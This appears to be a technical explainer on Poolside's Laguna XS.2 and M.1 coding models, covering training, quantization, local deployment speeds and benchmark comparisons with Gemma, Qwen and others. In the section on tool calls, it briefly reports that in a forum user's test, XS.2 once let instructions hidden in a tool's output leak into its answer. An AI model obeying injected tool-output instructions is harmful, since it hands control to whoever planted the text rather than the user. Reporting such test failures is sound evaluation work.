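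*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives clearer evidence of how much clipping matters. It tested a model of about a billion parameters on school maths, with attempts up to 32 updates old. Two methods with clipped ratios scored between 52% and 54%, about the same as with fresh attempts. Scores fell to between 46% and 49% when the ratios were unclipped or left out. Neither of the clipped methods was CISPO, and both had much tighter limits than Poolside's.

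*Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that training with a fixed clipping limit becomes more fragile as attempts become more outdated, and proposes tighter limits for the most outdated tokens. Poolside's limit is both fixed and wide, so its runs depended on keeping attempts fairly fresh. Poolside says the runs stayed stable and kept improving for many days. It has not published scores from before and after this stage, so outsiders can't tell how much reinforcement learning added to what the models had learned by imitation.

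### The harness customers get

Poolside ran the reinforcement learning with pool, the same harness that customers get, so any change it makes to pool for customers also becomes part of the next training run.

Poolside found that a missing line break or an extra space in the message format could make a trained model significantly worse. During training, its software therefore rebuilt the conversation after every response in the format customers would get, and checked that the result matched the original character for character.

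The disadvantage is that a model can become too used to one harness. XS.2 and M.1 trained with other harnesses only by imitation, in that 3% of the fine-tuning data. Poolside also used several harnesses in reinforcement learning for Laguna S 2.1, but still lists "harness overfitting" among that model's limitations. When another program has a tool very similar to one of pool's, S 2.1 sometimes calls it as if it were pool's and corrects itself only after an error message. XS.2 probably has the same weakness, perhaps more severely, but Poolside has not published a comparison.

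### What does "trained from scratch" mean?

Poolside says it trains all its models from scratch, by which it means that it does its own data work and uses its own training code and reinforcement learning system. The phrase more commonly means that training starts from random parameters instead of an existing model. By Poolside's account, the Laguna models fit both definitions. Either definition allows for some training text written by other developers' models.

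Some of the fine-tuning data came from another developer's model. Poolside says an "open-source teacher model", which it doesn't name, generated the coding trajectories that contain no reasoning. These make up about 30% of the data, or 12 billion tokens per pass. Trajectories with reasoning make up another 45% and use tasks from similar sources, but Poolside doesn't say which model generated those trajectories.

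Learning from another model's output in this way is called distillation. Even at the higher estimate, with both coding parts counted, the teacher's trajectories come to 30 billion tokens per pass, which is tiny next to 30 trillion. They could still have a strong influence, because they were the main examples of how to work through a coding session. Laguna may have picked up the teacher's habits of searching, editing and testing, along with some of its errors. Reinforcement learning can correct such habits, but only where they affect the reward.

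Laguna's tool-call format resembles that of the GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. This is weak evidence about which model was the teacher, because Poolside says it chose its formats to fit open-source conventions.

Many coding models rely far more than this on another company's work. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* describes a 106-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect built on Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, built Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Starting from an existing model saves most of the cost of pre-training and leaves more time for specialised work. Federico Cassano of Cursor told Sequoia Capital that a model has finite capacity, so his team trains on large amounts of coding data and tries to free the parameters from "distractions".

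A company that starts from another developer's model parameters inherits that model's vocabulary, attention design and training data, often without being able to inspect the data. Poolside could choose all three for XS.2, but its records can link the teacher's trajectories only to the task and the model that attempted it, not to the data the teacher was trained on.

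## Can XS.2 run on a personal computer?

XS.2 can run on a well-equipped personal computer, but usually only in compressed form, because the original weights are too large for most laptops and graphics cards. Compressed to about 5 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 20 GB, which fits on a 24 GB graphics card or a Mac with 36 GB of memory.

### How much memory do the weights need?

The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight:

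- 16 bits: 33.4 billion × 2 bytes, or about 67 GB
- 8 bits: 33.4 billion × 1 byte, or about 33 GB
- 4 bits in three quarters of the layers and 8 in the rest (5 on average): 33.4 billion × 5/8 bytes, or about 21 GB

Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, Poolside quantized only the MoE layers, so its compressed versions are somewhat larger than this calculation suggests. The 2 billion parameters outside the experts take up 4 GB at 16 bits. The table's sizes for Poolside's three compressed versions are estimates that include this 4 GB. The last row is a file from Lucebox, which develops software for running models on consumer hardware. The file's size comes from Lucebox's *Laguna XS.2 GGUF*.

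| Version | Bits per expert parameter | Size of weights |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 (original) | 16 | 67 GB |
| FP8 | 8 | about 35 GB |
| INT4 | 4 in the first 30 layers, 8 in the last 10 | about 24 GB |
| NVFP4 | 4, plus scale factors | about 22 GB |
| Q4_K_M (Lucebox) | 4.85 on average for the whole model | 20.3 GB |

Hugging Face labels the NVFP4 version "20B", although it has as many parameters as the original. Hugging Face probably counts each pair of 4-bit numbers packed into a byte as one parameter.

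A 36 GB Mac has about 16 GB left after loading a copy of XS.2 as small as Lucebox's. The KV cache, as calculated earlier, takes 2.7 GB for a session of 131,072 tokens and 5.4 GB for 262,144. That leaves 10 to 13 GB for macOS, the code editor and the commands the agent runs. Poolside gave those commands 8 GB in most of its own benchmark tests. The claim that 36 GB is enough therefore holds for a 4-bit copy, but a large project leaves little memory to spare. The FP8 version would leave almost nothing for the rest of the system.

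The cache can also be larger than in this calculation. Many programs store it at 16 bits per number by default, which doubles its size. Lucebox allows nearly 6 GB for a 131,072-token cache even at 4 bits. The ten global layers need only about 1.5 GB at that precision, so its software may also be storing old keys and values for the windowed layers, which no longer use them.

### Why is the model fast if it isn't small?

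To generate a token, the chip has to read every parameter the token uses from memory. It does little arithmetic with each one, so with only one user, the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The top speed is roughly the memory bandwidth (how much data the chip can read per second) divided by the amount of data it reads per token.

Nvidia's RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020 with 24 GB of memory, can read about 936 GB per second. For each token, XS.2 reads its 3 billion active parameters, which take up about 1.8 GB at 4.85 bits each, so the card's memory speed limits it to about 510 tokens per second. An equally compressed dense model of the same total size would have to read all 20.3 GB for every token, which limits it to about 46 tokens per second. Lucebox measured 113 tokens per second for XS.2 on this card, far below its theoretical limit but more than twice the dense model's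 limit.

All the experts have to be in memory, but software can keep some of them in the computer's main memory instead of on the graphics card, although fetching them takes time. In a June post collected on Backlist's *@poolsideai* (2026), Poolside reported that a program called Luce Spark ran XS.2 in 14.6 GiB (15.7 GB) of graphics memory at about 100 tokens per second, compared with about 119 when the whole model was on the card. Luce Spark probably moves experts in this way. It allows the model to run on a 16 GB card with a modest loss of speed, about 16%.

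Poolside's own 4-bit versions shrink the file more than they reduce the data the chip reads for each token. The NVFP4 file is a third the size of the original, but the chip reads about 4.6 GB per token instead of 6 GB. This is because about two thirds of the active parameters are outside the routed experts, mostly in attention, and Poolside left those at 16 bits.

### How Poolside compressed the model

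Quantization stores each number as a small whole-number multiple of a scale factor shared by a group. With a scale of 0.1, four weights of 0.70, −0.32, 0.12 and 0.04 become 7, −3, 1 and 0, which fit in 4 bits each. The model then uses 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0 instead of the original values. A single extreme value can erase the detail in the rest of its group because it raises the shared scale. If the group also contains a weight of 7.0, the scale has to rise to 1.0, and the same four weights come back as 1, 0, 0 and 0.

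**FP8** caused the fewest problems. Poolside stored both the expert weights and their activations (the numbers a layer calculates for each token) in 8 bits. Each 128-by-128 block of weights shares one scale factor, and so does each run of 128 activations. Poolside first applied SpinQuant, a published method that rotates lists of numbers to spread extreme values over many positions. For example, rotating the pair (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives (5.7, 5.7). The software adjusts the weights in advance to match, so the rotation does not slow the model down. Poolside found no measurable loss of quality compared with the original.

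**INT4** stores the weights as 4-bit whole numbers but leaves the activations at 16 bits. Poolside again used SpinQuant, then AWQ, which uses sample data to find the most important weights and protect them from rounding. The samples were 128 long agentic trajectories. The first attempt still lowered quality noticeably.

Poolside traced the loss to extreme activations, which begin to build up around layer 30 of 40. A layer multiplies activations by weights, so a large activation magnifies the rounding error in a weight. An error of 0.02 changes the result by 0.02 if the activation is 1, but by 2 if it is 100. Poolside therefore used 4 bits only for the first 30 layers and kept the last 10 at 8 bits, which makes their rounding errors much smaller.

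**NVFP4** is Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format, in which each group of 16 numbers has its own 8-bit scale. Direct conversion lowered quality, and this time mixing 4-bit and 8-bit layers did not solve the problem. Poolside turned to quantization-aware distillation, which trains the compressed model to match the original:

1. The original model processes a fixed set of texts, and the software saves its results.
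2. The compressed model processes the same texts. The software keeps its expert weights at 16 bits but rounds them to NVFP4 for each prediction, so the predictions include the rounding errors.
3. The software compares the two models' probabilities for all 100,352 tokens in the vocabulary.
4. Training adjusts the 16-bit expert weights to bring the probabilities closer together. All other parameters stay fixed.

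To save storage, Poolside kept the original model's final list of 2,048 numbers for each position in the texts, rather than all 100,352 probabilities. This list is 49 times shorter, and Poolside recalculated the probabilities from it when needed.

### What does compression do to quality?

Poolside's failed attempts hurt performance mostly on agentic coding tests, and less on traditional single question-and-answer tests. Poolside suggests that tasks with strict formatting are especially sensitive. A malformed tool call can make a step fail even if the model's approach was right.

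Errors can also accumulate over a long session. Suppose compression raises the chance of a fatal mistake from 0.1% to 0.5% per response. That would lower the score on a single-turn test by only 0.4 percentage points, but it would cut the chance of avoiding such a mistake over 100 steps from 90% to 61%. This exaggerates the effect, because real agents can recover from many mistakes, but a good score on short questions is still weak evidence that a compressed model will work as an agent.

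Poolside says its final compressed versions lost only a little quality, but the technical report contains no table of their scores. The model pages for Poolside's *Laguna XS.2-FP8* and *Laguna XS.2-INT4* show benchmark results only for the uncompressed model, labelled "BF16". So does the copy of the NVFP4 page hosted by FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers.

The missing comparison exists for XS.2's successor, Laguna XS 2.1, which has the same size and layout. The table combines scores from Poolside's *Laguna XS 2.1-FP8* and *Laguna XS 2.1-INT4*. It shows the percentage of tasks solved on a single attempt, with the variation between runs.

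| Benchmark | BF16 | FP8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.9 ± 0.9 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 71.7 ± 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 63.2 ± 1.4 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 63.4 ± 1.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 47.6 ± 1.0 | 48.0 ± 0.9 | 48.7 ± 0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.5 ± 2.8 | 40.2 ± 2.7 | 37.1 ± 2.7 |

The compressed versions scored higher in six of the eight comparisons, but all the differences are small enough to be chance, and compression is unlikely to improve a model. The results are good evidence that compression doesn't make the model much worse, although a drop of a few points on Terminal-Bench could go unnoticed. The results probably also apply to XS.2, because the INT4 version of XS 2.1 uses the same mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit experts.

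They are less informative about the files that many people run at home. Lucebox's Q4_K_M version uses a different compression method, and Lucebox tested it by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity rose from 10.76 to 11.29, or 4.9%. The test covered only 20 passages of 512 tokens, each far shorter than a coding session. Lucebox also took the passages from the collection it had used to tune the compression, so the loss on other text may be larger.

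### Speeds on real machines

On the RTX 3090, Lucebox measured 113 tokens per second with 128 tokens of context, 104 with about 1,000 and 65 with about 4,000. At 65 tokens per second, the model would take about 13 minutes to write 50,000 tokens, not counting time spent running tools. Coding sessions are often much longer than 4,000 tokens, so they may run even more slowly. However, much of the slowdown probably comes from Lucebox's software, because the longer context adds little data to read. For each new token, the GPU reads 1.8 GB of weights, and the keys and values for 4,000 tokens add only about 0.2 GB at two bytes per number.

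Processing a long prompt takes time as well. Lucebox's software took 15.9 seconds to produce the first token from a 128K-token prompt, while llama.cpp, a widely used program for running local models, took 86.6 seconds. Users don't have to wait that long at every step if the software keeps the KV cache between calls.

A second set of measurements comes from *New Model*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum. A user ran the NVFP4 version on two linked DGX Sparks, small desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each. Together they generated 70.9 tokens per second at the start of a session and 57.1 after 8,192 tokens. With four requests at once, they generated a total of 169.7 tokens per second at the start.

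That user had also turned on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass. Poolside's draft model, DFlash, has five layers and proposes up to seven tokens per pass. Poolside reports that the main model accepts about 70% of them at each position on coding tasks. If each guess has a 70% chance of being accepted and the main model stops at the first rejection, a pass yields about 3.1 tokens on average. The speedup is smaller than 3.1 times because different tokens need different experts, so the chip has to read more weights to check eight tokens than to generate one.

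Lucebox trained its own draft model for XS.2. According to Lucebox's *Laguna-XS.2 DFlash*, the speed on a mixed set of tasks was 65 tokens per second with the latest version, up from 50 with the previous one, and 41% of the latest version's guesses were accepted.

Neither Poolside nor Lucebox gives a speed for XS.2 on a Mac. The closest published test is Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio*, which used a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with nearly the same total and active parameter counts as XS.2. A Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip generated tokens faster than Nvidia's GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark, at every context length tested, but it processed prompts more slowly. The Mac's memory bandwidth is 546 GB per second, twice that of the GB10.

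If a Mac reached the same share of its theoretical limit as the RTX 3090 did (about 22%), XS.2 would generate about 65 tokens per second on that M4 Max. Macs with 36 GB have slower memory, at about 150 to 410 GB per second depending on the chip, so XS.2 would generate roughly 18 to 50 tokens per second on them. These are rough estimates because the software for Macs is different.

### Problems with software and tool calls

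Poolside lists support for XS.2 on personal computers through Ollama and mlx-lm. It also lists support in vLLM, SGLang, Transformers and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, which people mostly use on servers. The model has not always worked in software listed as supporting it.

The most serious fault affected the compressed versions of XS.2 in vLLM releases before 0.22.0. They could produce scrambled text on any Nvidia chip outside the Hopper generation. Hopper includes the H200s that Poolside trained on but no consumer graphics cards. Poolside attributes the fault to a bug in how vLLM handled the number of attention heads, which varies between layers in XS.2. The bug appeared only with an 8-bit KV cache, so users of older vLLM releases could avoid it by switching to a 16-bit cache, which uses twice the memory.

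Mac users have had trouble with XS 2.1. Poolside warns on its INT4 page that chatting with the model through Ollama on a Mac may return empty output, and that it does not yet fully understand why. It suggests, among other options, using a Linux machine with an Nvidia chip, although the same page advertises the model as suitable for a 36 GB Mac. *Laguna XS 2.1 8bit*, a version that mlx-community volunteers converted for Macs, notes that mlx-lm did not yet support the Laguna architecture and links to a proposal to add support. Poolside's page for XS.2 has no warning about empty output, but it recommends mlx-lm.

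Tool calls also depend on the software, because a program called a parser has to recognize the requests in the model's output and pass them to the harness. For XS 2.1-INT4, Poolside tells users of older vLLM versions to use the GLM 4.7 parser instead of Poolside's own.

The forum user with two DGX Sparks also tested XS.2 on 69 short tasks using everyday tools such as email, weather and web search. It passed 55, partly passed 7 and failed 7, for a score of 85 out of 100. In one failure it called the web search with an empty query, and in another its output was not valid JSON, a data format that programs read. It also failed to look up a required stock price, and once let instructions hidden in a tool's output leak into its answer. The user tested only the NVFP4 version, and only once, so the failures may come from the original model, the compression or chance.

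One participant in the same discussion found XS.2 similar to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but less wordy. Another, who had benchmarked XS.2, wrote that it "did a fair bit worse than Qwen".

XS.2 also works with other harnesses. Poolside's page on Ollama lists single commands for starting it in Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and two others. Poolside's benchmark scores for XS.2 don't cover these programs. Poolside designed XS.2 to work best when the harness sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request. A harness that deletes the reasoning to save space may get worse results, so this setting is worth checking.

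## Does XS.2 outperform Gemma 4, and how do the two models rank?

According to Poolside's figures, XS.2 is better than Google's Gemma 4 31B at repairing existing software but worse at general work in a terminal. The lead in software repair is probably real, but its size is uncertain because different companies tested the two models in different ways. Neither Laguna model had the best scores among open models of its size in spring 2026, and newer models have since scored much higher than both.

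### What the four benchmarks test

Each benchmark places an agent in an isolated software environment, gives it a task and checks the result automatically. Poolside reports pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt, averaged over several runs.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects. The agent receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* explains, the agent submits a patch, which the benchmark evaluates automatically. Some of the hidden tests failed before the original fix and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass. In the restaurant example, a patch that splits the bill correctly but breaks the receipts would fail. Software engineers reviewed every task, but Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks,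 estimates that 5 to 10% are still flawed.

SWE-bench Multilingual works the same way. It has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine programming languages, according to SWE-bench, so it shows whether a model's skill extends beyond Python.

SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in several languages. They usually need larger changes than those in Verified. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded thousands of attempts by XS.2 on both benchmarks. The median attempt edited the code twice on Verified and four times on Pro.

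Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out on the command line, such as setting up a server or getting old software to compile. A script then checks the state of the machine. Many tasks depend more on knowing system tools than on finding a bug in a large project.

### The scores

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Poolside tested the Laguna models itself, once for the launch and again in May 2026, and took the other scores from publications.

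| Model | Total / active parameters (billions) | Verified | Multilingual | Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laguna XS.2, launch** | 33 / 3 | 68.2 | 62.4 | 44.5 | 30.1 |
| **Laguna XS.2, May** | 33 / 3 | 69.9 | 57.7 | 46.3 | 35.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 / 31 | 52.0 | 51.7 | 35.7 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 / 3 | 69.2 | 60.3 | 44.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 / 3 | 73.4 | 67.2 | 49.5 | 51.5 |
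| Devstral Small 2 | 24 / 24 | 68.0 | 55.7 | – | 22.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not public | 73.3 | – | 39.5 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | not public | – | – | 52.4 | 46.3 |
| **Laguna M.1, launch** | 225 / 23 | 72.5 | 67.3 | 46.9 | 40.7 |
| **Laguna M.1, May** | 225 / 23 | 74.6 | 63.1 | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 / 13 | 79.0 | 73.3 | 52.6 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 / 17 | 76.2 | 69.3 | 50.9 | 52.5 |
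| GLM-4.7 | 355 / 32 | 73.8 | 66.7 | – | 41.0 |
| Devstral 2 | 123 / 123 | 72.2 | 61.3 | – | 32.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not public | 79.6 | – | – | 59.1 |

Between April and May, both Laguna models' scores rose on three benchmarks and fell by more than 4 points on Multilingual, after Poolside changed its test settings. The comparisons below use the May scores unless they mention the launch.

### How large must a gap be to matter?

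A benchmark is a sample of the work a model might do, and another set of similar tasks would give a slightly different score. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error, a measure of this variation, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For XS.2 on Verified, that is √(0.699 × 0.301 ÷ 500), or about 2 percentage points.

The difference between two models' scores is also uncertain. Both models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises both scores, and the error in the difference depends on the share of tasks that only one of them solves. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports this share for pairs of agents on 250 Verified tasks. It was 12% for two successive versions of Claude Opus and 28% for two versions of GLM. If it is 25% for the models in the table, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(0.25 ÷ n) for n tasks. Chance alone would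 produce a gap more than twice that size only about one time in twenty.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard error of XS.2's score | Twice the standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.1 points | 4.5 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 2.9 points | 5.8 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 5.1 points | 10.6 points |

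An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a single benchmark run can be unrepresentative, according to SWE-rebench, another coding benchmark. Averaging several runs reduces that variation, but it doesn't make the 89 tasks more representative of terminal work.

### XS.2 against Gemma 4 31B

XS.2 leads Gemma by 17.9 points on Verified, 6.0 on Multilingual and 10.6 on Pro, and trails it by 7.2 on Terminal-Bench. At launch the leads were 16.2, 10.7 and 8.8 points, and the deficit was 12.8. XS.2's leads on Verified and Pro are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. Its current lead on Multilingual is only just above the threshold. Gemma's lead on Terminal-Bench was above the threshold at launch but is now below it.

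These calculations assume that both models were given the same test, but they were not. Poolside took Gemma's scores from Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops competing models and published the scores when it released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The table compares Poolside's May settings with those Alibaba Cloud gives for Gemma.

| | XS.2 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Poolside | Qwen team |
| Harness for the three SWE benchmarks | pool | Qwen's internal harness, with a shell and file-editing tools |
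| Context window for those benchmarks | 256K tokens | 200K tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro tasks | some environments and checks patched by Poolside | some tasks corrected by Qwen |
| Harness for Terminal-Bench | pool | Terminus-2 |
| Limit on Terminal-Bench | 500 steps | 3 hours |
| Hardware per Terminal-Bench task | 32 CPUs, 48 GB | 32 CPUs, 48 GB |

The harness is probably the most important difference. Poolside did all of XS.2's reinforcement learning in the pool harness, whereas Google is unlikely to have trained Gemma on Qwen's internal harness.

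Changing the harness can change a score by as much as XS.2's lead. According to *LAGO* (2026), published SWE-bench results for the same model range from 25% to 62%, depending on the harness and the context allowed. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, GPT-5 mini's solve rate was 6 percentage points lower with version 2.0 of mini-SWE-agent, a very simple public harness, than with version 1.7.

A developer's reported score can be much higher than the same model's result in a simple harness. Poolside's comparison also includes Devstral Small 2 at 68.0% on Verified and Devstral 2 at 72.2%, both reported by their developer, Mistral. With mini-SWE-agent, each solved about 53% of the 250 tasks in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. The choice of tasks may explain part of the gap, but 15 to 19 points is far too much for sampling error alone. If a harness that suited Gemma raised its score by that much,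 XS.2's lead on Verified would almost disappear.

The choice of harness can also change how models rank. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested several models in four harnesses and found that performance depended on the combination of model and harness. In one of its tests, MiniMax and Qwen models did best in the OpenCode harness with 200 skills (packaged instructions) to choose from, and in Pi CLI with 900.

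Gemma scored higher than XS.2 on Terminal-Bench even though Gemma ran in Terminus-2, a public harness, and XS.2 ran in the harness it had trained with. Gemma's lead might well be larger if both models ran in Terminus-2.

XS.2 is probably still the better model for repairing software. It leads on all three SWE benchmarks, and Poolside trained it specifically for such work, whereas Gemma is a general-purpose model. But we can't tell from these scores whether its advantage is 18 points or 5. Running both models in mini-SWE-agent, the harness SWE-bench uses for its default leaderboard, would give a much better estimate.

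Gemma 4 also accepts images, while XS.2 works only with text. Alibaba Cloud reports that the 31B version of Gemma 4 scores 80.4 on MMMU, a test with questions about diagrams and other pictures.

### What XS.2 gains from using fewer parameters

Gemma 4 31B is a dense model and uses about ten times as many parameters per token as XS.2. Poolside says it included dense models to highlight this difference in efficiency. The two need about the same memory at the same compression, but XS.2 can be much faster. On the RTX 3090 described earlier, it ran at more than twice the highest possible speed for a dense model of similar size.

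The per-token comparison leaves out how many tokens and steps each model needs. A model that takes twice as many steps loses much of its speed advantage, and neither Poolside nor Alibaba Cloud reports how long its model's attempts were.

### The smaller Gemma

Gemma 4 26B-A4B is closer to XS.2 in design. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active. Poolside left it out of its agentic comparison, although including it would have made XS.2 look much better. Alibaba Cloud reports these scores:

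| Benchmark | XS.2, May | Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.9 | 17.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 57.7 | 17.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 46.3 | 13.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 35.7 | 34.2 |

The smaller Gemma's low SWE-bench scores are hard to explain by a lack of programming skill. Alibaba Cloud reports that it scored 77.1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, close to the 31B version's 80.0 and above Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's 74.6. But on SWE-bench Verified it scored 35 points below the 31B version and 53 below the Qwen model. It may often have made invalid tool calls in Qwen's harness or stopped too early. Either would be a weakness in an agent, but another harness might reduce it. The 31B version's scores come from the same harness, which is a reason to be careful with them too.

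A small test on home hardware gave a different result. In *Gemma 4 vs Qwen3.5*, a developer who writes as msf compared compressed copies of the two smaller models on tasks in the programming language Go. Gemma more consistently produced code that compiled and ran. But msf also found that every major conclusion from the first single runs had been wrong or misleading, so the test is weak evidence about the models in general. It does suggest that Gemma's 17.4% reflects the test conditions as much as the model.

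In a fairer comparison with the smaller Gemma, Poolside tested the base versions of both models, before post-training, with its own evaluation software. XS.2 scored higher on all ten tests, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*.

| Test of base models | What it tests | XS.2 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | mixed reasoning | 80.9 | 76.4 | 86.3 |
| MMLU-STEM | science and technology | 78.1 | 70.4 | 80.2 |
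| MMLU-Pro | harder general knowledge | 53.0 | 47.5 | 62.5 |
| GSM8K | school maths | 84.2 | 75.4 | 91.5 |
| MATH | competition maths | 58.8 | 38.9 | 60.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | competition programming | 29.3 | 18.1 | 24.4 |
| MultiPL-E | programming in many languages | 58.4 | 45.1 | 57.9 |
| BigCodeBench | programming with libraries | 53.8 | 44.6 | 52.0 |
| CRUXEval-I | finding a program's input | 61.9 | 54.7 | 66.0 |
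| CRUXEval-O | predicting a program's output | 71.7 | 60.0 | 71.9 |

XS.2's base model leads Gemma's by 4.5 to 19.9 points. Poolside even adjusted Gemma's prompt on MultiPL-E because the standard format lowered its score. This is good evidence that XS.2 had the stronger base model, especially for code and maths. But the comparison covers only the smaller Gemma, not the 31B version, and base scores don't reliably predict how finished models perform. The same Gemma scored 18.1 on LiveCodeBench v6 as a base model in Poolside's test and 77.1 after Google's post-training in Alibaba's. The test settings differ, but post-training must account for most of such a large rise.

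Qwen3.5's base model beats XS.2's on seven of the ten tests, including all five outside programming. XS.2's base model wins the other three, which test writing code, but two of those wins are by less than 2 points.

### XS.2 against Qwen and other small models

The most direct rival to XS.2 is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is almost the same size and which Alibaba released in the same month. It scores higher on all four benchmarks. Its leads of 3.5 points on Verified and 3.2 on Pro could each be due to chance, but its leads of 9.5 on Multilingual and 15.8 on Terminal-Bench are too large for that. Both developers used their own harness for the SWE benchmarks, so XS.2 has no obvious disadvantage there. Qwen's Terminal-Bench score comes from a public harness.

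XS.2 is about level with the older Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It leads by 0.7 points on Verified and 1.7 on Pro, and trails by 2.6 on Multilingual and 4.8 on Terminal-Bench. All four gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Poolside says it used the highest published score for each rival, but it gives Qwen3.5 a 69.2 on Verified, while Alibaba Cloud lists 70.0. With Alibaba Cloud's figure, Qwen3.5 would lead by a negligible 0.1 points.

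XS.2 scores about 2 points higher than Devstral Small 2 on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, and 13 points higher on Terminal-Bench, while using an eighth as many parameters per token. XS.2 therefore had the best SWE-bench scores of the small open models from outside China in Poolside's comparison. This matters to organisations that won't use Chinese models, but Qwen3.6 was a stronger choice for others at the same speed and size.

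### M.1 against larger models

DeepSeek-V4-Flash outscores M.1 on all four benchmarks, by 4.4, 10.2, 3.4 and 11.1 points in the order of the table. It uses 13 billion parameters for each token and M.1 uses 23 billion, so it needs little more than half as much computation per token. It needs more memory because it has 284 billion parameters in total. Steel.dev, a site that collects published scores, lists DeepSeek's 79.0 on Verified under the name "DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max". A maximum reasoning setting usually makes a model write more tokens, which could offset some of the reduction in computation.

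Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is also ahead of M.1 on all four benchmarks, although only its 6.2-point lead on Multilingual exceeds the threshold for chance. M.1 and GLM-4.7 are about level on the three benchmarks where both have scores. M.1 is slightly ahead of Devstral 2 on the SWE benchmarks and 13 points ahead on Terminal-Bench.

M.1 compares least favourably with the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has less than a sixth of its total parameters and about an eighth of its active ones but scores higher on Multilingual, Pro and Terminal-Bench. M.1 leads only on Verified, by 1.2 points. Any of these gaps could be due to chance, so the two are best treated as equals, but M.1 needs several data-centre chips while the Qwen model can run on a good personal computer. These results fit Kant and Warner's description of M.1 as a generation behind.

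### Have independent testers confirmed the scores?

Independent testers appear not to have published scores for either Laguna model on these four benchmarks. LabIndex, a directory of AI companies, noted that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis did not track Poolside as of June 2026. LabIndex also said that its own Laguna figures came from Poolside. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a suitable independent test, which uses 484 of the 500 tasks and the same token limits for every model.

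Silva and colleagues come closest to a neutral comparison. They ran XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in mini-SWE-agent on all 500 Verified and 731 Pro tasks, with up to ten attempts per task. They were testing whether they could tell from a model's internal numbers if its code is correct, not comparing the models, but they also recorded whether the code passed the tests after every edit. They published the data, so anyone could calculate each model's success rate under the same conditions.

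On Verified, the median attempt took 55 steps with XS.2 and 39 with Qwen, and 57% of XS.2's attempts reached 50 steps, compared with 40% of Qwen's. On Pro, the medians were almost the same, at 56 and 54. XS.2 may therefore take longer than Qwen to finish simpler repairs, even if both generate tokens at the same speed. Step counts alone do not show which model did better, because extra steps can be careful testing or wasted effort.

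Tunguz, a venture investor, counted how often programmers named each model in a Hacker News discussion about replacing Claude or GPT with a local model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B led with 33% of mentions, followed by Qwen's 27B model. Gemma 4 31B was also in the top four, but Laguna was not. Mentions measure popularity rather than quality, and the Qwen and Gemma families were much better known than Poolside.

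### Where the models stand in late 2026

The best models now solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified. On 1 September 2026, the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard from Vals AI, another independent tester, showed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4%, both in mini-SWE-agent. M.1 scored 74.6%, more than 20 points lower, even though Poolside tested it in the harness used to train the model. Vals AI has since archived the leaderboard.

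M.1's direct competitors have improved quickly on SWE-Bench Pro. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (November 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 61.8%, up from 52.6% for the version in Poolside's comparison. M.1 scored 49.2%, and Claude Opus 5.5 has reached 89.9%. The newer DeepSeek model also scored 87.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark on which M.1 scored 45.8%. Scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

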